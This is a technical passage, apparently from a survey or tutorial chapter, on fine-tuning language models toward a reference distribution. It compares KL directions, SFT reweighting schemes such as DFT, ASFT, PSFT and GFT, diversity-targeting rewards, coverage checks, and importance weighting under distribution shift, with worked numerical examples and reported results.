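A judge can also use a reference answer as a guide when grading another answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that references written by leading models made weaker AI judges much more accurate, and that human-written references could improve stronger judges too. They then had models improve themselves with such judges. This worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the references or using judges without references, and about as well as training with a specialised reward model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality.

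This kind of judge serves a different goal from RAL's. It can give the top score to an answer that no reference writer would have produced, and it can score an accurate terse answer as high as a full one. The model can therefore outperform the references. In the running example, however, one reference in ten is wrong, and a judge that relies on a wrong reference may mark down a correct answer.

Grading quality also doesn't preserve variety, because a quality judge gives the thousandth copy of a good story the same score as the first. A resemblance judge or feature matching is a better choice for simulated surveys or varied fiction.

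### What chance-level accuracy means

Developers may be tempted to treat a judge that can no longer tell the two sources apart as proof of success. On equal numbers of reference and generated answers, the best possible judge is right with probability

½ + ½ TV(π, ρ)

Its accuracy therefore measures the distance to the reference distribution and says nothing about errors that the references share.

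| Model | Full / terse / wrong | Wrong answers | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 30% | 65% |
| Exact match to the references | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| Intended behaviour | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0 | 0% | 60% |
| Always full and correct | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0% | 65% |

The judge can more easily tell a model's answers from the references when the model behaves exactly as intended than when it copies the references' mistakes. In Bou and colleagues' multiplication task, the judge's accuracy approached chance (50%) as the model became accurate, but only because every reference was correct and each question had one answer. On Countdown-Code, where many expressions can be correct, the judge stayed above chance even as the model overtook one trained with a checker.

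Accuracy near 50% can also mean that the judge is weak or out of date. The biomedical experts identified the generated grant abstracts 45% of the time, close to chance, while the AI evaluators identified them 65% of the time. The accuracy of the judge trained alongside the model repeatedly fell as the model learned new ways to fool it, and then recovered.

A developer can test for a weak judge by training a new, larger one from scratch on the finished model's answers and held-out references. If the new judge's accuracy also stays near 50%, the answers probably match the references well on everything the judge has access to. Checking whether the answers are correct requires evidence the judge didn't have, such as the results of running the programs or laboratory records to compare with the reported findings.

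## Choosing a divergence and checking what was dropped

The choice of divergence, the measure of mismatch that a training method minimises, matters mainly because real models don't match the reference distribution exactly. The divergence determines which errors remain. A common one is that the model gives fewer kinds of answer than its designers wanted.

This narrowing can come from the reference set, perhaps because the writers seldom showed a behaviour or a filter removed it, or from training that drops a behaviour the set contains. In the running example, the designers want 40% of answers to be terse, but only 20% of the references are. If 19% of the trained model's answers are terse, the training worked and the developer needs different references. If only 3% are, the training removed most of the terse answers, and adding more references from the same writers may not restore them.

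### What each direction of KL gives up

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and one bad answer. The reference distribution gives them 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The model can't match this, and training has to choose between two versions of it:

| Model | A | B | Bad | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Focused | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

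Forward KL is lower for the spread model, even though that model is wrong 40% of the time. Forward KL averages over reference answers, and nearly half of these are B. The focused model gives B a probability of only 0.01, which adds 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01), or 1.93 nats, to its divergence. Giving probability to bad answers raises forward KL only because it leaves less for A and B.

Reverse KL is lower for the focused model, which has almost lost B. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so the spread model's bad answers add 0.4 × log(0.4/0.01), or 1.48 nats. The focused model's overuse of A also adds to its total, but its neglect of B adds almost nothing because it so rarely gives that answer.

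Researchers therefore often call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in the distribution, but these labels only describe tendencies. Suppose we vary the spread model's error rate and split the remaining probability equally between A and B. Reverse KL favours the spread model until its error rate reaches about 26%, and forward KL favours it until about 81%. So reverse KL favours dropping a good answer only when keeping it brings in too many bad ones. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows something similar with continuous data, where the single bell curve that best fits a mixture of two under reverse KL can stretch across both peaks.

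The difference also depends on the model having limited flexibility. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a sufficiently flexible model can closely match a target with several peaks by minimising KL in either direction.

A developer can also choose a divergence between forward and reverse KL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses α-divergences, which range from forward KL as α approaches 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. Settings near forward KL keep more of the original variety but lose some precision.

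The choice often depends on the available data. Forward KL needs samples from the target, and a reference set consists of such samples. Reverse KL needs the probability of each of the model's answers under ρ, which is unknown, so developers estimate it with a density ratio or a judge. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a developer can calculate how much the reward favours one answer over another, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that sampling from the target is intractable.

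Forward KL covers only what the reference set contains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training a model to cover new reference answers can shift probability away from its older abilities.

### Why penalised reinforcement learning narrows answers

Penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL to the starting model tilted by the reward, so the narrowing may already be present in that target. GX-Chen and colleagues compare two answers under it:

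log(π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂)) = log(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the target makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two correct solutions have equal rewards and one starts out 15 times rarer, it stays 15 times rarer in the target for any β. Changing the penalty to forward KL doesn't raise its relative probability either.

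GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that loss of variety is often optimal under the objective rather than a failure of training. This is convincing when rewards differ, but when they are equal, the target only preserves the starting model's proportions among correct answers, and training can leave much less variety than the target would.

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model until it solved mathematics problems in five languages at roughly equal rates, then rewarded only correct answers. The model concentrated on Chinese for one set of problems and Spanish for another. The ideal target would have kept each language in proportion to its starting share times its accuracy, so the target alone could explain this concentration only if accuracy differed enormously between languages.

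*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, which applies when the model can't reach its target. Suppose training begins from the spread model above, a checker gives A and B a reward of 1 each, and the focused model is the only alternative. The spread model's penalised reward is 0.6. The focused model's is 0.99 − 1.09β, because its KL from the starting model is 1.09 nats. The focused model scores higher when β is below about 0.36, even though the ideal target for small β is half A and half B.

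GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks the good answer z that the starting model finds most likely, then gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β·log(π0(z)/π0(y))

If z has a probability of 20%, y has 1% and β is 0.1, then y's reward is 0.30 higher than z's. This offsets y's lower starting probability, so both answers are equally likely under the target. The researchers report better and more varied answers from language models and models that design molecules.

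MARA produces equal shares rather than the reference shares, so it doesn't suit a simulated poll with a 60–40 split. It also depends on the reward being right. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer gets a bonus too, and the bonus is larger the rarer the answer was in the starting model.

### Why surprising references pull hardest

Supervised fine-tuning has the opposite bias, which shows up in its gradient, the direction in which it changes the model. Reinforcement learning averages reward × ∇log π(y) over the model's own answers, where ∇ means the change with respect to the model's weights. The SFT gradient can take the same form if we multiply and divide by π:

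−Σ ρ(y)∇log π(y) = −Σ π(y) · [ρ(y)/π(y)] · ∇log π(y)

So SFT acts like reinforcement learning with ρ/π as the reward. If the prompt has a single reference answer, the reward is 1/π for reproducing it exactly and 0 for everything else. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) derives this form and attributes unstable training and poor results on new problems to the 1/π weight, which is 1,000 for a reference token with a probability of 0.001.

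The effect is smaller than that number suggests. A language model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A small increase in a token's score raises its probability π in proportion to π(1 − π), so after multiplying by 1/π, the push on the score is 1 − π, which never exceeds 1. Still, SFT pushes the score of a reference token with a probability of 0.001 about ten times as hard as that of one with a probability of 0.9.

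A surprising reference token may belong to a rare good answer or to a mistake, and SFT treats both alike. Forward KL therefore keeps answer B, but a few wrong references can also have a large effect.

### Changing the weight

Wu and colleagues' Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which cancels the 1/π. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), which does this only when the probability is below a threshold. The table shows how strongly each method raises the score of a reference token, using an illustrative threshold of 0.3 and leaving out GFT's other changes.

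| Token's probability | SFT | DFT | GFT's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

DFT almost ignores references to which the model assigns very low probability. It also no longer trains the model to match the reference distribution. For a one-token answer, its gradient equals the gradient of Σ ρ(y)π(y), the chance that the model's answer equals a randomly drawn reference. In the example with A and B, an exact match to ρ scores 0.490 on this measure, and so does the focused model. A model that always answers A scores 0.495, so fully optimizing this measure would eliminate both the bad answer and B.

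This trade can be worthwhile in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five tests. They also ran importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which Qin and Springenberg proposed in 2025.

| Model | Before | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 18.2% |
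| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 39.6% | 37.2% |

The answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, which favours methods that sharpen a model, so some of the gain might disappear if the SFT models answered at a lower temperature. The gain may also depend on the quality of the references. On a cleaner set of solutions, DFT's lead over SFT for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 13.6 points to 9.0. This fits the idea that DFT helps by ignoring errors, though the two sets also differed in other ways.

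DFT did worse than SFT when the model needed to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model assigns low probability to a reference answer containing a fact it hasn't learned, so DFT gives that answer little weight and reinforces answers the model already considers likely.

iw-SFT multiplies each reference answer's loss by q(y)/ρ(y), where q is a second distribution. The idea comes from a lower bound on expected reward. Choosing q = ρ gives ordinary SFT, and the bound becomes tighter as q approaches the trained model. But moving q towards the model also shifts weight to answers that the model already gives often, so this method too can neglect unfamiliar references.

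Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe a feedback loop in DFT. Answers that the model finds likely get more weight, which makes them likelier still, and training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Their method, ASFT, adds a small penalty, 0.05 × KL(π0‖π), for drifting from the starting model. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical questions and averaged its accuracy over three multiple-choice tests:

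| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4% |
| SFT | 33.4% |
| SFT with the penalty | 31.0% |
| DFT | 29.2% |
| ASFT | 42.0% |

The penalty didn't help SFT, so the gain came from combining it with DFT's weighting. With 100,000 questions, DFT overtook SFT (38.1% against 35.7%), and ASFT's lead over DFT narrowed to about two points. The penalty preserves what the starting model already does, so it can't help the model learn a behaviour found only in the references.

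*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how fast the model changes. Its method, PSFT, compares each reference token's probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the token's probability is 28% higher than under the copy, the token stops contributing to training until the copy is refreshed. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 25 refreshes at that pace, so PSFT learns surprising references slowly but doesn't discard them.

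When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on long mathematical solutions, PSFT did slightly worse than SFT on mathematics (35.9% against 36.8%) but much better on seven other tests (59.3% against 50.5%). The largest difference was in following instructions, where the original model scored 78.1%, the SFT model 33.5% and the PSFT model 69.8%. A version of PSFT that began with ordinary SFT scored best on mathematics but only 33.1% on following instructions, so the early, unrestricted updates seem to cause most of the loss in that ability.

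Gan and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same mathematics data. These are averages over six tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5% | 48.3% | 36.6% |
| SFT | 46.8% | 53.6% | 40.0% |
| DFT | 49.7% | 56.8% | 40.8% |
| ASFT | 43.6% | 58.5% | 36.7% |
| PSFT | 43.9% | 53.7% | 40.4% |
| GFT | 54.9% | 61.8% | 41.3% |

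DFT's advantage over SFT is much smaller here than in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and ASFT and PSFT sometimes lose to SFT. GFT had the highest average each time, but it also trains on a larger model's answers and on scored samples of its own, so its lead doesn't come only from reweighting.

The opposite kind of weighting can also work. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each problem twice, checks both answers, and multiplies the SFT loss on the reference solution by the fraction of attempts that failed. Problems the model solves both times therefore add nothing to the loss. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 56.4% before training, 52.2% after ordinary SFT and 57.4% after SFT with the weighted loss.

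This doesn't contradict DFT, which weights tokens rather than whole problems, but the two methods treat data errors very differently. If a problem's answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly keeps failing the check, so the faulty reference keeps its full weight.

Before choosing any of these methods, a developer can read the hundred reference answers with the lowest average probability per token under the starting model. If most are errors, a method that discounts surprising references is reasonable. If most are correct facts or legitimate but unusual answers, ordinary SFT or a slower method such as PSFT is safer.

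### When annotators prefer the familiar

A better divergence or optimiser can't restore variety that annotators removed when labelling the data. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that annotators systematically favour familiar text. They argue that this typicality bias is a central cause of mode collapse, the loss of variety after post-training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that, even among equally correct answers, annotators favour answers to which the base model assigns high probability, and that collecting more preferences doesn't remove the effect.

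The tilted-target formula shows how a mild bias can grow. Suppose annotators' preferences add α·log π0(y) to the reward. The target then becomes proportional to

π0(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

The starting model might give three equally good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, the target squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. If β is a quarter of α, the exponent is 5 instead of 2, and the most common answer gets 97%.

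*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give answers more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset, so collapse isn't inevitable. It also notes that some model families lose the most variety during SFT and others during preference training, so a developer should sample answers after each stage.

The collapse is sometimes nearly complete. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. Raising the temperature can't restore an even choice, because the preferred option's score was sometimes over 14 nats above the others'. That gap makes the preferred option more than a million times as likely at temperature 1 and still about 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2.

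Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program can then draw one at random. This uses the model's ability to describe a distribution, but doesn't widen the range of answers the model gives to ordinary prompts.

Other methods change the training data. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Spectrum Tuning, which trains on diverse valid outputs, and DivPO, which keeps rare but high-quality answers when selecting preference data. Both depend on someone having already collected those answers.

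### Training towards chosen proportions

If the developer can name the categories that matter, training can target their shares directly. Kulkarni and colleagues' method, MaD-RL, samples a group of answers to each prompt, sorts them into categories, and rewards answers from categories with too small a share. The reward that Arabi and colleagues used for coin flips corresponds to squared error, and MaD-RL adds rewards for other divergences. One of these is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each of two distributions to their midpoint. With p as a category's target share and q as its actual share, the rewards are:

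| Divergence | Reward | p = 20%, q = 1% | p = 20%, q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | p − q | 0.19 | −0.40 |
| Forward KL | p/q − 1 | 19 | −0.67 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/q) | 3.0 | −1.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log((p + q)/2q) | 1.2 | −0.20 |

Forward KL responds most strongly to a category that has almost disappeared. When the task was only to pick one of five valid options, forward KL matched the target most closely, though both KL rewards led to more invalid answers than the other two rewards.

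The ranking of these rewards changed when the researchers combined them with a reward for correctness. Besides the mathematics problems, they trained the model to write programs in five languages. One target gave every language an equal share. Another excluded the two languages that come first by default, such as Python and C++, and split the answers evenly among the other three. Reverse KL fitted this second target best on all three datasets. For programming, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target was 0.006 nats with reverse KL and 0.095 with squared error. The experiments don't show why the ranking changed, so a developer should test more than one reward.

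Controlling the proportions reduced accuracy:

| Task | Correctness only | With a target mix |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

Some of this loss comes from using languages in which the model is weaker, and a developer who only wants correct programs has no reason to accept that part.

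None of the rewards can raise the share of a category that the model never samples. With groups of 16 answers, a category with a true share of 1% is missing from 85% of groups. When every answer in a group belongs to the same category, they all get the same distribution reward, so that reward doesn't favour the missing categories. Some runs reduced a requested category to less than 2% of answers.

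For this reason, Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions in all five languages. They chose the version with the best coverage, because the most accurate one used only its strongest language. A similar warm start is necessary whenever the starting model almost never produces the desired behaviour.

### Checking what was dropped

The Good–Turing estimate measures how much of the reference distribution is missing from the reference set. The developer sorts the reference answers into kinds and divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the number of answers. If 120 kinds appear exactly once among 1,000 answers, about 12% of the reference distribution consists of kinds that the set doesn't contain.

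We can see why by removing each of the 1,000 answers in turn and checking whether the other 999 include another of its kind. 120 of the answers have no match, so a new reference answer has roughly a 12% chance of being a kind that isn't among the 1,000. If another 60 kinds appear twice, the margin of error on that estimate is about 3 percentage points.

If the estimate is high, collecting more answers from the same source would add variety. A low estimate doesn't rule out gaps in the intended behaviour, because it concerns only ρ. The result also depends on what counts as a different kind of answer, since almost every long answer is unique if differences in wording count.

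The developer can apply the same estimate to the trained model's answers. If 12% of the references are the only examples of their kind, but just 1% of an equal number of generated answers are, the model has probably lost many of the rarer kinds.

Precision and recall compare the generated answers with the reference answers directly. Precision is the share of generated answers that closely resemble some reference answer, and recall is the share of reference answers that closely resemble some generated answer. Low precision suggests that the model produces answers the references lack, and low recall suggests that it has dropped answers the references contain. Developers usually measure resemblance by distance in an embedding space, so they should read some matched pairs to check that the distance reflects differences they care about.

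Both measures can miss large changes in frequency. In the example with A and B, 1,000 answers from the focused model would almost certainly include B at least once, which is enough for full recall. The spread model would get full precision despite being wrong 40% of the time, because the references include the same bad answer. Removing known errors from the references before the comparison would lower the spread model's precision to about 60%.

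The developer can catch these changes by comparing each category's share of the references with its share of the model's answers after each stage of training. About 200 answers are enough to show that a category that should have 20% has fallen to 3%, but rarer behaviours need larger samples.

Random variation also makes a sample of answers diverge from the target even when the model matches it exactly. Kulkarni and colleagues calculated that 32 answers drawn from exactly the right mix of five equal categories have an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.017 nats from the target. A developer can simulate the corresponding figure for another sample size and treat only larger divergences as evidence of a mismatch.

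During reinforcement learning, measuring KL can show earlier that a model is losing behaviours. *ARMOR* (2026) measures KL in both directions between the trained model and the starting model. Strengthening the reverse-KL penalty greatly reduced reverse KL, but forward KL fell much more slowly. A model can therefore lose behaviours even when reverse KL is low. To estimate forward KL, the developer samples answers from the starting model and compares the probabilities that the two models give them. Doing this separately for each category shows which behaviours the model is losing.

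Counts pooled over many prompts can still miss a collapse. A model might use each of five languages for a fifth of all problems but always use the same language for any given problem. The pooled counts would match an even target, yet a user who asked the same question five times would see only one language. The developer should also sample several answers to each prompt and count the categories for each prompt separately.

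## Correcting for prompts the reference set under-represents

A model can match the reference answers on every kind of prompt and still do much worse in use than in testing, because hard questions may be far more common among users' prompts than in the reference set. If the mix of prompts is the only difference, a developer can correct for it without collecting new answers by giving more weight to examples of the kinds of prompts the reference set under-represents.

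### Weighting examples by their prompts

Let p_train(x) be the share of prompt x in the reference set, p_deploy(x) its share among users' prompts, and ℓ(x, y) the model's loss or error on an example. The average error in deployment is

Σ p_deploy(x)·ρ(y|x)·ℓ(x, y) = Σ p_train(x)·ρ(y|x)·w(x)·ℓ(x, y)

where w(x) = p_deploy(x)/p_train(x). The right-hand side is an average over reference examples, each multiplied by its importance weight, w(x). Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed this kind of weighting for cases such as surveys, where the people sampled differ from the whole population.

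In this made-up example, half of the users' prompts are hard:

| Prompts | Share of references | Share in deployment | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 2% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 5 | 30% |

The unweighted error on the reference prompts is 4.8%. The weighted error, which is what users will experience, is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 30%, or 16%.

The weighted estimate is noisier because half of it depends on a tenth of the examples. The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

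n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size for 1,000 examples is 1,000²/2,778, so they carry about as much information as 360 examples drawn from deployment. If only 1% of the reference prompts were hard, the effective sample size would be about 40.

The formula assumes that errors vary equally on all prompts. Here they vary more on hard prompts, so the 1,000 examples estimate the error only about as precisely as 250 examples from deployment would, with a margin of 4.5 percentage points. Adding 300 hard examples would roughly halve that margin. With the old mix, that would take about 3,000 more examples.

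### When the weights give the wrong answer

Weighting assumes that the right answer to each prompt stays the same. Suppose the hard prompts are about tax, and a change in the law outdates a fifth of their reference answers. If the outdated answers are spread evenly, and the model's answers that disagreed with the references are still wrong, a model that agrees with the references on 70% of hard prompts is now right on only 56% of them. The deployment error rises to 23%, but the weighted estimate stays at 16%. Training with these weights would also count each outdated answer five times. Weights that depend only on the prompt can't correct the outdated answers, so someone has to update them.

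Weighting the reference examples can correct for under-represented prompts only if every kind of prompt that users send occurs in the reference set. In *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, Grangier and Iter (2021) state this condition for training language models on weighted text. Suppose a tenth of users' prompts are in Spanish, the references contain no Spanish, and the other prompts are half easy and half hard. If the model gets 80% of the Spanish prompts and 16% of the others wrong, its error rate in deployment is 22.4%, but a weighted average over the reference examples gives 16%.

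The average of the true weights over the reference set equals the share of deployment that the set covers, which is 0.9 in this case. An average below 1 therefore shows that the set misses part of deployment. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 removes this evidence.

Rare prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If a kind of prompt makes up 5% of deployment but 0.1% of the reference source, a set of 1,000 references has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains one, that example gets a weight of 50.

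The developer also has to be able to estimate the weights, which takes a sample of users' prompts but, as Feng and Tian note, not answers to them. In the example, the deployment error is 2% plus 28% times the share of hard prompts. A sample of 100 user prompts measures that share to within about 10 points, so the estimated error could be anywhere from 13% to 19%. Real prompts aren't labelled as easy or hard, so developers usually need one of the density-ratio estimators described earlier, which add further error.

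Grangier and Iter separate the error due to the reference set being finite, which would remain even with perfect weights, from the error due to estimating the weights. They compare weighting with the simpler alternative of training only on a small set from the target domain. The better choice depends on the sizes of the two sets, how unequal the weights are and how well the developer can estimate them. By the effective-sample-size formula, about 360 answered prompts from deployment would be as useful as the 1,000 weighted references.

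Before launch, the developer may have no user prompts. They can still report the error for each kind of prompt and calculate the overall error for the worst plausible mix. If hard prompts are unlikely to exceed 70% of use, for example, the overall error is unlikely to exceed 21.6%.

### Why weights may not change a flexible model

Weights correct a measured error rate for any model, but they don't always change what a model learns. Suppose hard prompts make up 10% of the reference set, weighting raises their share to 50%, and the references show working for every hard prompt and no easy one. A model that can't tell hard prompts from easy ones has to show working at a single rate, and the rate that best fits the references is 10% without weights and 50% with them. A model that can tell the prompts apart learns to show working only for the hard ones, whatever the weights are.

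Shimodaira proved a general version of this result for large samples. The density ratio is the best weight when no setting of the model's parameters is exactly right. If some setting is right, equal weights are best, because that setting fits every kind of prompt and unequal weights only add noise.

Large neural networks can also memorise their training data, which makes importance weights matter even less. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most networks behaved like those trained without weighting. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their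 random starting values. Weights still had little effect when the researchers mislabelled 5% of the images, because the networks memorised the wrong labels too.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute this to the shape of the loss. If z is the margin by which a classifier scores the right label above the wrong one, the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks like e^(−z) once z is large. In the case above, a hard example weighs nine times as much as an easy one, so the two have equal influence when the hard example's margin is larger by log 9, or about 2.2. That difference becomes negligible relative to the margins as training makes both very large. With a loss that shrinks like 1/z, equal influence requires the hard example's margin to be three times the easy one's, however large the margins get.

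For a simplified linear model with unequal classes, Wang and colleagues prove that cross-entropy training ends with an error of at least 1/8 whatever the weights are, while their loss can bring the error close to zero. To do this, their theorem uses weights far more extreme than the density ratio, about 9³, or 729, if one class is nine times as common as the other. In tests on two image datasets, their loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) gives a more pessimistic analysis, which includes weights that change during training.

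These experiments mostly changed how common each label was, rather than each prompt, and the networks trained for much longer than is usual in post-training. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers normally fine-tune it for three or four passes over the data, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore still influence an ordinary fine-tuning run, but how much depends on when training stops, so a developer can't assume that a weight of 5 has its intended effect.

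Changing the data is more dependable than weighting the loss. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples of one class clearly changed the networks' predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo the change. A developer who can collect more answers to hard prompts should do that before relying on weights.

### Weighting preference data

Deployment can differ from preference data in the answers and the annotators' choices as well as in the prompts. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends DPO to cover all three. The method, IW-DPO, needs a small set of labelled comparisons from deployment. During training, it calculates the current model's loss on each comparison, or the rewards that the model implicitly gives the two answers. It then estimates how common those values are in the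 deployment set relative to the training set, and weights each training comparison by that ratio.

This is much easier than estimating a ratio for whole texts. But two comparisons that produce the same values get the same weight, even if only one is relevant to deployment.

The researchers tested three mixtures of relevant and irrelevant data:

- **Safety:** some of the helpful answers in training were harmful, but deployment called for harmless ones.
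- **Science:** training mixed science questions with science-fiction ones.
- **Culture:** training mixed American and Indian annotators' labels, and the test used Indian labels.

IW-DPO improved the overall win rate over DPO by about 4%. The improvement was smaller for culture than for the other two, and performance fell as the shift became more severe. In every case the training data included some relevant examples that could be given more weight. If all the labels were American, no weighting could recover the Indian annotators' views.

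Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address a shift in the answers alone. Their training data mix human-preferred answers with ones that language models wrote. A classifier estimates how likely each answer is to come from the preferred source, and the method, DoRA, turns those estimates into a weight h for each example. It then minimises

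λ log(average of exp(h·ℓ/λ))

The exponential comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the worst mix of data within a set KL divergence of the training mix. The exponential gives high-loss examples more influence. With λ = 1 and equal weights, an example with a loss of 2 has about 4.5 times the influence of one with a loss of 0.5. A high-loss example may be mislabelled, so DoRA also uses h. If the high-loss example has h = 0.25 and the other has h = 1, the high-loss example has a quarter of the other's influence.

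The researchers added DoRA to three methods that learn from ranked lists of answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's answers to the datasets' own preferred answers.

| Method and task | Original | Robust loss only | Weights only | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for lists, dialogue | 75.0% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
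| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| DPO for lists, summaries | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |

DoRA usually helped, but most of the gains were small, and using either part alone sometimes made results much worse. On a dataset whose preferred answers came from several models, DoRA lowered the AlpacaEval score of DPO's list version from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the classifier works less well when the preferred answers don't come from a single source. DoRA also leaves the mix of prompts unchanged, so it can't replace prompt weights for a model whose users ask harder questions.

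### When the model causes the shift

In a task with many steps, a model's earlier actions become part of its next prompt. If a coding agent edits the wrong file, it has to continue from a broken program, a situation that may never occur in an expert's demonstrations. The model's own mistakes therefore make the deployment prompts differ from the reference prompts, even if users request the same tasks.

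Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how such mistakes can compound. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step while it is in situations the expert would reach, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It makes 0.055 mistakes on average in a 10-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task, about 90 times as many. In general, the extra mistakes are at most T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in the expert's situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks show this quadratic growth.

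*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the argument to a small language model that learns to reason from a larger one's text. It gives a quadratic worst case for the total variation distance between the two models' whole answers. This is more pessimistic than necessary, because the chance that an answer departs from the teacher's at any point is at most the sum of the chances at each step, or Tε. The square appears only when we measure total error by counting every mistake after the first.

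Foster and colleagues use a similar idea to revise the classical result. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given situation. Until the first disagreement, the model and the expert visit the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever is in control. We can therefore measure that chance from demonstrations, even if they include none of the unfamiliar situations. In the 100-step example, the chance is 9.5%.

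The classical bound holds ε fixed as T grows, but a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. Foster and colleagues' likelihood guarantee, described earlier, limits the chance of any disagreement in a whole run. This limit doesn't grow with T, so the error rate per step has to fall as tasks get longer. If every step can earn a reward, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the models, a learner that can question the expert during training can't improve on this rate.

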